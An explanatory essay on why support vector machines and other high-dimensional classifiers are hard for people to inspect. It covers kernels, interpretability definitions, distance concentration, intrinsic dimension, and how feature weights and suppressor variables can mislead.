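# Why high-dimensional classifiers such as support vector machines resist human inspection

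## What does a support vector machine compute, and what would it mean to inspect it?

A support vector machine sorts cases into two classes. People supply examples whose class they already know, such as emails marked as spam or ordinary mail, and a training procedure finds a boundary between the two groups. The trained classifier then assigns each new case to a class based on which side of the boundary it falls on. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) described the version in general use. Researchers have since applied it to handwriting, documents, protein sequences and many other kinds of data.

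A trained classifier consists of some numbers and a short formula, and anyone who has both can compute its answer for any case. Whether that person can also understand the classifier by inspecting it depends on how many numbers there are and on what counts as understanding.

### Two words and two messages

Suppose an email program counts how often the words "free" and "winner" appear in each message. Each count is a *feature*, a measured property of the item being classified. Each message is then a point on a graph, with the count of "free" on the horizontal axis and the count of "winner" on the vertical axis. The graph represents the *input space*, which has one axis for each feature. The program learns from one ordinary message at (1, 1), the negative example, and one spam message at (3, 3), the positive example.

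A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant b:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

This score f(x) is the *decision function*, and its sign gives the class. The weights form the *weight vector* w. The points where the score is zero make up the *decision boundary*. For the two messages, training gives w = (0.5, 0.5) and b = −2. The ordinary message scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = −1, and the spam message scores 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1. The boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 4.

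Many other lines would also separate these two points. A support vector machine picks the line with the largest *margin*, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training examples. A vertical line halfway between the points has a margin of 1. The slanted line has a margin of 1.41, which is the largest possible, because the points lie 2.83 apart and any line between them must come within half that distance of at least one.

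When the scores are scaled so that the nearest examples get 1 and −1, the margin equals 1 divided by the length of the weight vector, here 1/0.71, or about 1.41. (Cortes and Vapnik measure the whole gap between the classes, so their formula has 2 as its numerator and would give 2.83.) Finding the widest margin therefore means finding the shortest weight vector for which every positive example scores at least 1 and every negative example at most −1.

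If we add a spam message at (5, 4) and an ordinary one at (0, 1) and retrain, the line does not move, because their scores of 2.5 and −1.5 put them on the correct sides and outside the margin. The two original messages still determine the line, and they are called the *support vectors*. In real data the classes usually overlap, so training usually allows some examples inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, at a penalty. Those examples also become support vectors.

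A person could draw all of this in a minute, using four dots, a slanted line, and a parallel line on either side to show the margin. The drawing is complete. It shows the class of every possible message and how far each message is from being sorted the other way. It also shows that the two words count equally and which two examples determined the line.

### Two ways to write the same score

The weight vector in the example, (0.5, 0.5), is a quarter of the support vector (3, 3) minus a quarter of the support vector (1, 1). Cortes and Vapnik prove that the best weight vector is always a weighted sum of training examples in which only the support vectors have nonzero coefficients.

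Substituting that sum into the score gives a second formula. It uses the dot product of two cases, which multiplies their matching features and adds up the results:

f(x) = 0.25 × (3, 3)·x − 0.25 × (1, 1)·x − 2

A new message at (4, 1) shows that the two agree. By the weights, it scores 2 + 0.5 − 2 = 0.5. By the support vectors, it scores 0.25 × 15 − 0.25 × 5 − 2, which is also 0.5. In general, with n features and m support vectors s₁ to sₘ, whose classes y are 1 or −1 and whose coefficients are α, the two forms are:

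f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

f(x) = α₁y₁(s₁·x) + … + αₘyₘ(sₘ·x) + b

The top line is a weighted sum of features, with one weight per word. The bottom line is a weighted sum of similarities to stored examples, with one weight per support vector. ("Similarity" is a loose term here, because a dot product also grows when a message contains more words.) Each line is the entire classifier, so a person can inspect either the weights on words or the weighted examples.

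### Kernels, and a second space

No straight line can separate two classes if one sits in the middle of the graph paper and the other surrounds it. Cortes and Vapnik handle such cases by computing new coordinates from the old ones, using functions chosen in advance, and drawing a flat boundary in the larger space that the new coordinates span. This larger space is called the *feature space*. The name is misleading because the features as supplied are the coordinates of the input space, and a lot of confusion about what people can and cannot see comes from mixing up the two spaces.

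A small case from *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) makes the construction concrete. Take two features and define the similarity of two cases as the square of their dot product, K(x, x′) = (x·x′)². Multiplying out the square gives

x₁²x′₁² + 2x₁x₂x′₁x′₂ + x₂²x′₂²

and this is an ordinary dot product between two points in three dimensions, each with the coordinates (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²). For the messages at (1, 1) and (3, 3), the short route gives 6² = 36. The long route computes (1, √2, 1) and (9, 9√2, 9) first and arrives at 9 + 18 + 9 = 36. A flat plane in the three-dimensional space can be a curve on the original sheet. The plane on which the first and third coordinates add up to 4, for example, is a circle of radius 2 in the input space, which is just the kind of boundary that the surrounded class needed.

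A function such as K, which measures the similarity of two cases and whose value equals a dot product in some feature space, is called a *kernel*. Replacing the dot product in the bottom line above with K turns a linear classifier into a curved one without anyone having to compute the new coordinates. *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) describes the result as linear in the feature space and, in the input domain, as a sum of kernels centred on training examples.

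The saving is large because feature spaces grow quickly. Consider a spam filter with a dictionary of 1,899 words and the kernel (x·x′ + 1)², which covers every product of up to two features. The feature space has one coordinate for each word, one for each word's square, 1,802,151 for pairs of different words, and one for the constant, which makes 1,805,950 in total. For n features and products of up to d of them, the total is the number of ways to choose d things from n + d, as *Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time* (2016) notes for the standard polynomial kernel. Cortes and Vapnik point out that products of four or five features from 200 inputs may require a billion dimensions.

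The Gaussian kernel, K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), requires an infinite-dimensional feature space. Similarity is 1 for identical cases and falls towards zero with distance, at a rate set by σ. Hofmann and colleagues note that this kernel is strictly positive definite, which means that the feature-space points for any set of distinct cases, however large, are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). A million such points need at least a million dimensions, and the set can always be larger, so no finite number of dimensions is enough.

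Even when the weight vector is infinite-dimensional, the classifier has a finite description. The *representer theorem*, which Hofmann and colleagues also set out, guarantees that the best solution is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training examples. The classifier can therefore be stored as the support vectors and one coefficient for each.

The boundary can still be drawn when the feature space is infinite, as long as there are only two input features. Suppose we train on the two original messages again, this time using a Gaussian kernel with σ set to 1. The coefficients are about 1.02 each and b is zero, so the score is positive wherever a message is nearer to (3, 3) than to (1, 1). The boundary is the same slanted line as before, which a person can draw on paper. With more examples the line would bend, but a computer could still colour the sheet point by point to show it. The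 spam filter's boundary can't be drawn because the filter has 1,899 *input* features, and this is true whether the kernel is linear or not.

The large feature space removes the short list of weights, so no number in the Gaussian formula belongs to "free" or to "winner". The scores also change meaning, because the Gaussian score depends on how closely a message resembles the stored examples. Both classifiers put the boundary in the same place and call a message at (10, 10) spam, but the linear one gives it a score of 8 and the Gaussian one gives it less than 10⁻²¹, since it resembles neither example.

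### Three things that inspection could mean

People who ask to inspect a classifier may want different things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers often call models interpretable without defining the term, and he divided transparency into three kinds.

*Simulatability* is the strictest standard. It requires that a person can take in the whole model at once, or at least work through every step from input to answer in a reasonable time. The two-word classifier passes easily. The linear spam filter is less clear. An email with 60 different dictionary words needs only 60 multiplications, which is tedious but possible by hand, but the whole model has 1,899 weights, too many to hold in mind at once. Lipton noticed the same difference in decision trees between the size of a model and the work needed for one case. If the filter also includes products of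 two words, the same email has 1,890 terms, and reading all 1.8 million weights at one per second would take about 63 eight-hour days. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but adds that human capacity is so limited that the threshold can vary by only a few orders of magnitude. A model with 1.8 million weights seems to fail any version of the standard.

A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning of its own. In a spam filter, a word count has a clear meaning, and the weight on a word seems to measure how strongly that word is associated with spam. Lipton warns against trusting such interpretations too readily. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or weak immunity. He also excludes models whose inputs are anonymous or heavily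 engineered, and a kernel creates many engineered inputs. The product of the counts of "free" and "winner" still makes sense, but the coordinates behind a Gaussian kernel have no everyday names, which leaves only the support vectors and their coefficients to interpret.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure rather than the trained model. Lipton's example is the linear model, for which people understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on new data. Support vector machines also do well by this standard, with or without a kernel. Training is a convex optimisation problem, so it cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, and Cortes and Vapnik show that the resulting decision function is unique. They also show that when the boundary separates the training examples perfectly, the expected error rate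 on new cases is no more than the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. This bound does not include the number of dimensions, and they report a real problem on which the ratio was as low as 0.03. The theory does not settle the choice of kernel, which a person still has to make before training. But it explains why engineers could comfortably adopt enormous feature spaces, since concern for accuracy gave them little reason to keep the space small enough for people to read.

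So a support vector machine's training algorithm can be transparent even when the model is neither simulatable nor decomposable. Lipton makes the same point about linear models in general. They keep their algorithmic transparency, but they lose simulatability when they have many dimensions and decomposability when their features are heavily engineered. He also sees value in explanations that don't depend on transparency. Human decision-makers have none of the three kinds of transparency, and people rely instead on what he calls post-hoc explanations, which convey something useful about a decision without revealing the mechanism that produced it.

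### Why disclosure and training are not enough

Many complaints about opaque algorithms have nothing to do with the number of dimensions. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity that writers had tended to merge, which the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) labels intentional, illiterate and intrinsic. Intentional opacity occurs when a company or agency conceals how its system works. Illiterate opacity occurs when only people with specialist skills can follow the system, even if its owner publishes it. Intrinsic opacity comes from a mismatch between optimisation in many dimensions and the way people reason.

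A court order or a freedom-of-information law can end secrecy, and education or a hired expert can make up for missing skill, but none of these helps with the mismatch. The owner of the spam filter could publish every coefficient, every support vector and the code. The engineer who trained it, who knows what each symbol in the formula stands for and can prove theorems about the training procedure, still could not picture a boundary in 1,899 dimensions or survey 1.8 million weights. Burrell also uses a spam filter of this sort as an illustration.

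High-dimensional classifiers are hard to inspect because of their intrinsic opacity, the kind that remains after full disclosure to a competent reader. Skill helps a little, since a practised analyst gets more out of fifty weights than a novice does. But practice does not increase the number of dimensions that can be plotted on paper, and no amount of training closes a gap of several orders of magnitude between the number of weights and the number a person can take in.

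## Why can people not see a boundary in many dimensions?

A computer can draw a two-feature classifier completely by colouring a sheet point by point. *DeepView* (Schulz, Hinder and Hammer, 2019) recommends this for two-dimensional data and gives two reasons it fails with more features. The number of positions to colour grows exponentially with the number of features, and no continuous mapping with a continuous inverse exists between spaces of different dimension. Any flat picture of a higher-dimensional space must therefore separate some neighbours or put different cases on the same spot.

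### Counting plots and cells

A person could instead plot each pair of features separately. The spam filter uses 1,899 words as features, so this would take 1,802,151 plots. Viewing each one for ten seconds would take about 626 eight-hour days.

Even a plot for every pair of words would not show the whole boundary, because a plot of "free" against "winner" shows it for only one setting of the other 1,897 counts. Suppose there are three features and the boundary is a sphere of radius 2 around the origin. With the third feature at 0, a plot of the first two shows a circle of radius 2. With the third feature at 1.9, the circle has a radius of about 0.6, and at 3 the plot shows no boundary. If the boundary is linear, changing the other counts shifts the line without turning it, so one plot per pair is enough to find the slope. But the slope is just the ratio of two weights, which anyone with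 the weight vector can calculate without a plot.

Checking every possible case also becomes impractical as features are added. If each feature can take ten values, two features give a grid of 100 cells and d features give 10^d. At 20 features, a computer that classified a billion cells per second would need about 3,200 years to check them all. The spam filter's grid has 10^1899 cells, or more than 10^571 if each feature records only whether a word is present.

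Neither people nor computers can check every cell, but a computer can still evaluate any single cell immediately, and a formula can settle questions about all of them together. For example, if a linear filter gives the word "free" a positive weight, adding that word never lowers a message's score.

### How many variables a person can handle

*How many variables can humans process?* (Halford et al., 2005) tested how many variables people can consider jointly by asking participants to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. In a two-way interaction, the effect of one variable depends on the value of another, as when "free" suggests spam only in messages that also contain "winner". In a three-way interaction, that dependence itself changes with a third variable. Interactions suit this test because people cannot easily split them into smaller problems and solve them one at a time.

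Participants' accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and they did no better than chance on five-way interactions. The researchers concluded that four variables are about the limit. Participants' confidence also fell, according to the University of Queensland (2005), so they had some sense that they were struggling. The blog post *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005) describes the participants as academics used to such data. If that is right, lack of training is an unlikely explanation.

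How much this matters depends on the classifier. A linear filter has no interactions, because each word contributes to the score independently of the others. A reader can inspect the weights one by one, and the difficulty is the length of the list. A filter with products of two words has two-way interactions, which people can understand individually, but there are 1.8 million of them. The Gaussian kernel multiplies one factor per feature, so each similarity it computes is a 1,899-way interaction.

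Working memory is also limited. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts its central store at three to five meaningful items in young adults. An item can combine many parts, so a reader may be able to hold forty words as the single item "money talk", but would then no longer be tracking their forty separate weights.

Spatial intuition is more flexible than one might expect. In *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans* (Aflalo and Graziano, 2008), five adults practised on their own computers in a virtual maze with four spatial dimensions. The directions along the fourth dimension were called "hot" and "cold", and the program tinted objects red or blue to help. Each maze had four straight corridors joined by three right-angle bends. At the end, the player had to point straight back at the hidden entrance, and the program measured the angular error.

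Random pointing gives an average error of 90°. Someone with perfect three-dimensional skills and no grasp of the fourth dimension could still do fairly well by ignoring one corridor, so the researchers simulated such a player, whose error averaged 28°. Four of the five people did better, averaging between 7.6° and 16.8° over their last ten mazes, after roughly one and a half to five and a half hours in the four-dimensional mazes. The fifth was still at 28.1° after more than three and a half hours. Five people is a small sample, but the researchers analysed each person separately over dozens of trials, and the four successes are hard to explain by three-dimensional strategies.

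So people can learn to reason spatially in one more dimension than they live in. In later virtual reality work, Wang (2009) had an experienced observer judge distances between the corners of four-dimensional tetrahedrons (*A case study on human learning of four-dimensional objects in virtual reality*), and Collins, Regenbrecht and Langlotz (2021) looked at how people come to understand four-dimensional space (*Expertise and Experience in VR-supported learning*).

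The maze method seems unlikely to scale to a spam filter. A player needs one kind of rotation for each pair of axes, or d(d − 1)/2 in d dimensions. That means three in three dimensions and six in the four-dimensional maze, but a maze with 1,899 dimensions would need 1,802,151 rotation controls. Its corridors would also be far more regular than a boundary that training has fitted to email.

### A strong signal that no plot shows

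Suppose someone did look at all the plots. They could still miss a difference that a classifier uses with great success.

Suppose two equally common classes are described by 1,000 independent features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. The positive class averages 0.1 higher than the negative class on every feature. With one feature, the best rule puts the threshold halfway between the two averages, 0.05 from each, and is wrong 48.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

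Now add up k features. The class averages of the sum are 0.1k apart, because every feature contributes its 0.1. The standard deviation of the sum is only √k, because independent variations partly cancel. Measured in standard deviations, the separation is therefore

0.1k / √k = 0.1√k

and the threshold lies half that far from each class average. If Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z, the error rate is Φ(−0.05√k).

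| Features used | Separation in standard deviations | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 48.0% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 47.2% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 43.7% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 30.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 5.7% |

All 499,500 two-feature plots look alike. Each shows two round clouds almost exactly on top of each other, and the best line for separating them misclassifies 47.2% of cases. An analyst who checked every plot would not find an informative one. With 100 cases per class, chance alone typically moves the difference between the two class averages by about 0.14, which is more than the true difference.

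The one good view is a histogram of the sum of all 1,000 features, which has two clear humps. But finding the right sum requires training, and the histogram does not show how the features produced it. The error rate is 5.7% only if the correct weights are known. A simple classifier that estimated them from 1,000 examples of each class would be wrong 7% to 8% of the time.

The benefit of combining features depends largely on their independence. If the 1,000 features were copies of a single measurement, using all of them would still give an error of 48.0%. Real features fall somewhere between independent and identical, so the square-root growth is a best case for a classifier with many weak features of this kind.

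When a boundary is curved, plots of two features can show no trace of it. Suppose three features are each 1 or −1 at random, and the class is the sign of their product. A plot of any two features has points at four positions, each with equal numbers of both classes, so a classifier using only those two features is wrong exactly 50% of the time. A classifier whose kernel includes products of three features can get every case right.

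### Most random views look alike

A *projection* can place cases along any weighted combination of the raw features, but a few random combinations may reveal little. Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* that, under suitable conditions, most projections are approximately Gaussian, so the points form a bell-shaped cloud.

*Approximation of Projections of Random Vectors* (Meckes, 2009) gives conditions under which the positions of cases along a random axis approach a normal distribution with a fixed variance σ² as the numbers of cases and features grow. Nearly all cases must have a squared length close to σ²d, where d is the number of features, and nearly all pairs of cases must have a dot product that is small compared with d, which makes them almost perpendicular. Meckes extends this result to views with several axes, including ordinary two-dimensional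 plots.

A random direction in many dimensions behaves much like a list of independent normal numbers. Each case's position along that direction is a weighted sum of those numbers, so it is also close to normal, with a variance equal to the case's squared length divided by d, the number of dimensions. If the cases have equal lengths, their positions all have the same variance, and if they are perpendicular to each other, their positions are nearly unrelated. The positions then look like a fresh sample from a bell curve, whatever the original data were.

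Dümbgen and Zerial (2011) show in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* that conditions of this kind are also necessary. If the lengths vary, the typical projection is a mixture of Gaussian clouds with the same centre but different widths. They warn that data may not be normal in all dimensions even if several projections look normal.

For independent features, this version of the condition requires the mean of the squared feature averages to shrink towards zero. In the 1,000-feature example, that mean is 0.0025 when measured from the midpoint between the classes, against a variance of 1, so the example nearly meets the condition. A random axis typically separates the two classes by about 0.1 standard deviations, no more than a single raw feature does. The best axis separates them by 3.16 standard deviations, but fewer than one random axis in 10²² would separate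 them by even one.

The theorem applies to views picked at random, so it does not cover a plot of two raw word counts, which would mostly show a clump of zeros. It also does not rule out searching for a better view, which statisticians call projection pursuit. *Projection pursuit via kernel mean embeddings* (Duembgen, 2024), for example, combines a global search with local improvements to find the views that differ most from a Gaussian mixture.

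Searching for a view that separates the classes can find one that does so only by chance, so the result needs checking on new cases. Dümbgen and Zerial bound the typical gap between a sample's view and the true one by a multiple of √(k/n) for a random view with k axes and n cases. For the worst view, the bound is a multiple of √(d/n), where d is the number of features, so it is uninformative when there are as many features as cases. If 1,000 messages with 1,000 features are linearly independent, some axis puts every spam message at 1 and every ordinary one at −1, even if a coin toss decided each label.

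### When everything is about equally far away

People read maps and scatter plots by judging which points are near and which are far, but in many dimensions this contrast can fade. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) proved in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* that if the variation in distances shrinks to zero relative to their average as dimensions are added, the farthest point eventually becomes hardly farther than the nearest. Independent features with the same distribution meet this broad condition, as do some data sets in which every feature is correlated with every other. In their simulations, the effect could appear with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

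For two standard Gaussian points, the squared difference on each feature averages 2. In 10,000 dimensions the squared distance therefore averages 20,000, so the distance is about √20,000, or 141, with a standard deviation of about 1. In two dimensions the average distance is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 0.9. The average is about 80 times larger in 10,000 dimensions, but the spread is almost the same. *Local Cluster Cardinality Estimation for Adaptive Mean Shift* (2025) derives the general pattern, in which the variance of the distances stops depending on dimension while their mean can keep growing. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates it with 10,000 distances in 300 dimensions, most of which were around 25 and none below 20.

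Among 1,000 such points in 10,000 dimensions, the nearest to a new point would be about 139 away and the farthest about 144. A flat map cannot show distances this similar, because at most three points on a flat surface can all be the same distance from each other. A map of 1,000 points has to put some pairs close together and others far apart, even though their distances in the data are nearly equal.

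Similarity to stored examples also becomes less informative. *PACE* (2026) notes that a Gaussian kernel loses contrast when most distances fall in a narrow range. In the 10,000-dimensional example, most pairs have a similarity between 0.36 and 0.38 when σ is 100, and every similarity is practically zero when σ is 1. A reader therefore learns very little from being told that a message "resembles" a certain support vector. *Prediction hubs* points out that a small amount of noise is also likely to change which example is nearest, and *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes the same problem for search systems that return the nearest stored items.

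A classifier can still work under these conditions. In the 1,000-feature example, two cases from the same class are on average about 44.72 apart and two from different classes about 44.83. Because the distances have a spread of about 1, no one could see the classes in a table of them. The classifier with the right weights still gets 94.3% of cases right because it adds up a thousand small differences in the same direction, whereas in a distance the variation from every feature hides them.

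### Real data often take up fewer dimensions

The results on random views and on distances are strongest when data vary in many unrelated directions, but real data often don't. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) describes the *manifold hypothesis*, the assumption that high-dimensional data lie on or near a smooth structure of lower dimension. For example, points on the surface of a cylinder have three coordinates, but two numbers, an angle and a height, are enough to locate them, so the *intrinsic dimension* is 2 and the ambient dimension is 3.

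If data with 10,000 features lie in a flat five-dimensional subspace, the contrast between near and far distances is the same as in five dimensions. Pairs of cases are also no longer nearly perpendicular, so the Diaconis–Freedman conditions don't hold and random views can reveal structure. Beyer and colleagues similarly noted that their own theorem doesn't apply when every feature is a copy of the first, because the data then lie on a line and the nearest neighbour is as meaningful as in one dimension. Tight clusters are another exception, because a case inside one is clearly closer to its own cluster than to the others.

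Redundancy in the data weakens these effects but does not always remove them. *A Fixed-Radius Distance-Band Benchmark for Dimensionality-Reduction Fidelity* (2026) uses highly redundant data sets, in which the concentration of distances does not destroy the signal. The benchmark still measures short distances separately, because in high dimensions almost all pairs of points are at similar middle-to-far distances and very few are close.

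How well the reply holds for a given data set depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, which analysts have to estimate. Some methods use the rate at which the number of points within a small radius grows as the radius increases. Doubling the radius takes in about twice as many points on a curve, four times as many on a surface and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. The ratio between the distances to a point's second-nearest and nearest neighbours therefore also depends on the dimension. If the data are spread evenly at that scale, the logarithm of this ratio averages 1/d, so an analyst can average the logarithms over all points and take the reciprocal to estimate d. Analysts can also use local principal component analysis, which counts the directions in which the points in a small neighbourhood spread out appreciably.

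A large number of dimensions is hard to measure partly because the typical ratio changes little when the number is already large. The ratio is 1.65 in two dimensions, 1.025 in forty and 1.014 in seventy, so telling forty from seventy means detecting a difference of about 0.01. When data are sparse, the points treated as nearby may also be too far away for the assumption of even spread to hold.

*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) compares ten estimators of intrinsic dimension on artificial data whose dimension is known. For a ten-dimensional structure, their estimates were between 8.6 and 11.0. For a related structure with 70 dimensions, six estimators gave only 32 to 40, but local principal component analysis gave 71 and two others came within one of the true value.

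Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, prove that their ratio-based method converges to the true dimension whatever distribution produced the data, but convergence alone does not establish how many cases an accurate estimate needs. *HomID* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly tested estimators on simple, low-dimensional artificial structures. A low estimate for a real data set is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, especially since several common methods tend to underestimate. Even a correctly measured intrinsic dimension of 15 would be well above the four variables in Halford's study, and the coordinates would be curved and might not correspond to anything with a name.

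### The classifier also has answers where there are no data

The manifold hypothesis describes the data, but the decision function accepts any list of 1,899 numbers, including lists unlike any message anyone has sent. If the data follow a ten-dimensional structure, they pass through about 10^10 of the grid's 10^1899 cells, while the classifier assigns a class to every cell.

In the two-message example, both training messages lie on the diagonal, where "free" and "winner" appear equally often. The support vector machine gives each word a weight of 0.5, but a different classifier could give "free" a weight of 1, ignore "winner" and keep the same constant of −2. The two classifiers agree everywhere on the diagonal, because both give a message at (t, t) a score of t − 2. But if a spammer drops "winner" and writes "free" three times, the message is at (3, 0). The support vector machine scores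 it −0.5 and classifies it as ordinary mail, while the other classifier scores it 1 and classifies it as spam.

Even an accurate picture of the diagonal could not show an inspector which of the two classifiers was in use. A Gaussian kernel's similarities fall toward zero far from the support vectors, so the sign of the constant b alone decides the class of almost the entire input space. Inspectors may reasonably ignore most of that space, because no message will ever fall there, but not the regions just outside the data, where new kinds of email appear and where a spammer would look for a way past the filter.

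## Can the weights or the support vectors be read instead?

Someone who cannot see a boundary can still print the numbers that define it, either as feature weights or as support vectors with their coefficients.

### A spam filter read word by word

In her 2016 paper on opacity, Jenna Burrell read the weights of a spam filter, a linear support vector machine with a dictionary of 1,899 words. A positive weight pushes a message towards spam, and the top weights included 0.500810 for "our" and 0.464474 for "click". "Nigeria" had a weight of −0.001861, about 270 times smaller in magnitude than that of "our", so it very slightly favours ordinary mail.

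Many people would look for "Nigeria" first, because it is the stock setting of a scam in which a stranger promises a share of a fortune. When Burrell tested the filter on a scam email, it classified the email as spam, but it let the same email through without the word "please" and the mention of money. A human reader would still recognise the edited version as a scam, because the story has not changed.

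The weights fully explain this result. Deleting a word with a positive weight always lowers a linear filter's score, and these deletions brought the total below zero. The audit therefore found a real weakness. The filter responds to everyday sales vocabulary, so a scammer can get the same scheme past it by changing a few words.

The audit left other questions open. The top of a sorted list may explain little of a given decision, because sixty words with weights of 0.01 together add more to the score than "our" does. One edited email doesn't show how many other scams would pass. The list of weights also doesn't show why "Nigeria" has the weight it does, which someone maintaining the filter would want to know. Perhaps few training emails contained the word, or it was as common in ordinary mail as in spam, or it did signal spam but other words in the same emails already provided the same information.

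### Units and copies

A weight depends on the unit of its feature. Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, imagine a cancer test that multiplies tumour size in square millimetres by 0.3 and percentage growth by 0.5, so growth seems to matter more. If a doctor records size in square centimetres, the same test needs a weight of 30 for size, and size seems to matter more. They conclude that linear models are not unconditionally interpretable, but accept that weights can be meaningful when all features measure the same kind of thing, such as pixel brightness.

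In that example only the printed number changes, but training a support vector machine on rescaled data changes the classifier itself. The two messages at (1, 1) and (3, 3) gave "free" and "winner" a weight of 0.5 each. Suppose a programmer records each "winner" as 10, which moves the messages to (1, 10) and (3, 30). Training now gives weights of about 0.0099 and 0.099. One "free" adds 0.0099 to the score and one "winner" adds 0.99, so "winner" now counts a hundred times as much as "free", when before they counted equally. This happens because training finds the shortest weight vector that separates the classes, and a feature with large values needs only a small weight to separate them.

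Analysts usually avoid arbitrary units by dividing each feature by its standard deviation before training. Arbitrary units are mostly not a problem in Burrell's list, since all its features are words.

Ranking words by weight can also mislead because words often occur together. Suppose ten words appear only in one standard footer, so every email contains all of them or none. The footer's effect on the score depends only on the sum of their weights. If that sum has to be 0.5, putting it all on one word adds 0.25 to the squared length of the weight vector, which training tries to keep small. Giving each word 0.05 adds only 10 × 0.0025 = 0.025, less than any other division, so training shares the weight equally. An analyst who sorts the list will rank each footer word below an unrelated word with a weight of 0.1, although the whole footer has five times that word's effect.

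Copying a feature can increase the copies' combined influence while reducing the weight of each one. If the two-message example has ten identical features for "free" and one for "winner", training gives all eleven a weight of 1/11, or 0.09, so the printed list shows eleven equal numbers. Yet the ten copies together add 0.91 for each occurrence of "free", up from 0.5, while the weight of "winner" has fallen from 0.5 to 0.09.

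Training methods that favour fewer features may keep one footer word and drop the other nine, which makes the list shorter but leaves those nine out of it. Real words are rarely perfect copies of each other, so they usually share weight less evenly. Sharing could explain why "Nigeria" has such a small weight. But equal sharing cannot by itself make a telling word's weight negative, because identical features all get weights of the same sign.

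### A feature that only cancels noise

A feature can even have a large weight when it contains no information about the class. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two channels of a brain recording. The first picks up the signal of interest together with a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat:

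x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

Subtracting the second channel from the first leaves the signal, so the best weights are (1, −1). The weights are equal in size, even though a classifier that used only the second channel, x₂, would do no better than guessing. A reader who judged relevance by the size of a weight would wrongly conclude that the two channels are equally informative.

Let the signal be 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let the noise be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses only x₁ is wrong 15.9% of the time, and one that uses both channels is never wrong. A support vector machine also finds the weights (1, −1) if the noise varies enough in the training data. The two classes lie along parallel slanted lines, and the widest gap between them is perpendicular to those lines.

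Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a *suppressor*. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so adjusting for age makes a blood pressure reading more informative, and a model will give age a weight. The same could happen with word counts. If long emails contain more of every word and spam is no longer than ordinary mail, a filter may give a common word such as "the" a negative weight only to correct for length.

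The weight of a suppressor can exceed that of the informative feature. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the class averages are 1.5 and −1.5 on x₁ and both zero on x₂, and the noise in the two features is negatively correlated. The best weight on x₂, the uninformative feature, is twice the weight on x₁. This is partly because x₂ varies much less than x₁. If both features are divided by their standard deviations, the weight on x₂ falls to about 0.43 times the weight on x₁, which is still far from zero.

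How far suppressors distort a list of weights depends on the correlations in the noise. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the best weights for a general two-feature case of this kind. If c is the correlation between the noise in the two features and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations, the weights satisfy

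w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

If the two features have equal standard deviations, the suppressor gets a tenth of the informative feature's weight when their correlation is 0.1 and nine tenths when it is 0.9. The weights can therefore be a fairly reliable guide to which features are informative when features are weakly correlated, but a reader needs to see the correlations to know whether they are.

### Turning weights into patterns

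Haufe and colleagues correct for suppressors by multiplying the weight vector by the covariance matrix of the features. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The matrix holds this number for each pair of features, with each feature's own variance on the diagonal. If the signal has variance 1 and the noise is independent of it with variance v, the matrix for the heartbeat example has the rows (1 + v, v) and (v, v). Multiplying it by the weights (1, −1) gives

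for x₁: (1 + v) × 1 + v × (−1) = 1

for x₂: v × 1 + v × (−1) = 0

Haufe and colleagues call the result, (1, 0), an *activation pattern*. Each entry is the covariance between a feature and the classifier's score, apart from a scale factor common to all entries. The score here equals the signal, which is unrelated to x₂, so the entry for x₂ is zero. The correction also works in the example with weights of 1 and 2. There x₁ has a variance of 3.27, x₂ has a variance of 0.15 and their covariance is −0.30, so the pattern is 3.27 − 0.60 = 2.67 for x₁ and −0.30 + 0.30 = 0 for x₂.

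Haufe and colleagues then simulated recordings from 64 channels in an eight-by-eight grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left of the grid, and a much stronger disturbance appeared in the upper left and upper right. They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 measurements each, trained logistic regression classifiers (another kind of linear classifier) and compared the weights and the patterns with the true location of the signal. The patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true location. The weights had a correlation of 0.44 with ordinary training, and 0.65 or 0.76 with two common penalties on large weights. All the weight vectors had large values in the upper right, where there was no signal, and these values were stable enough across repetitions that they would have been significant in a statistical test.

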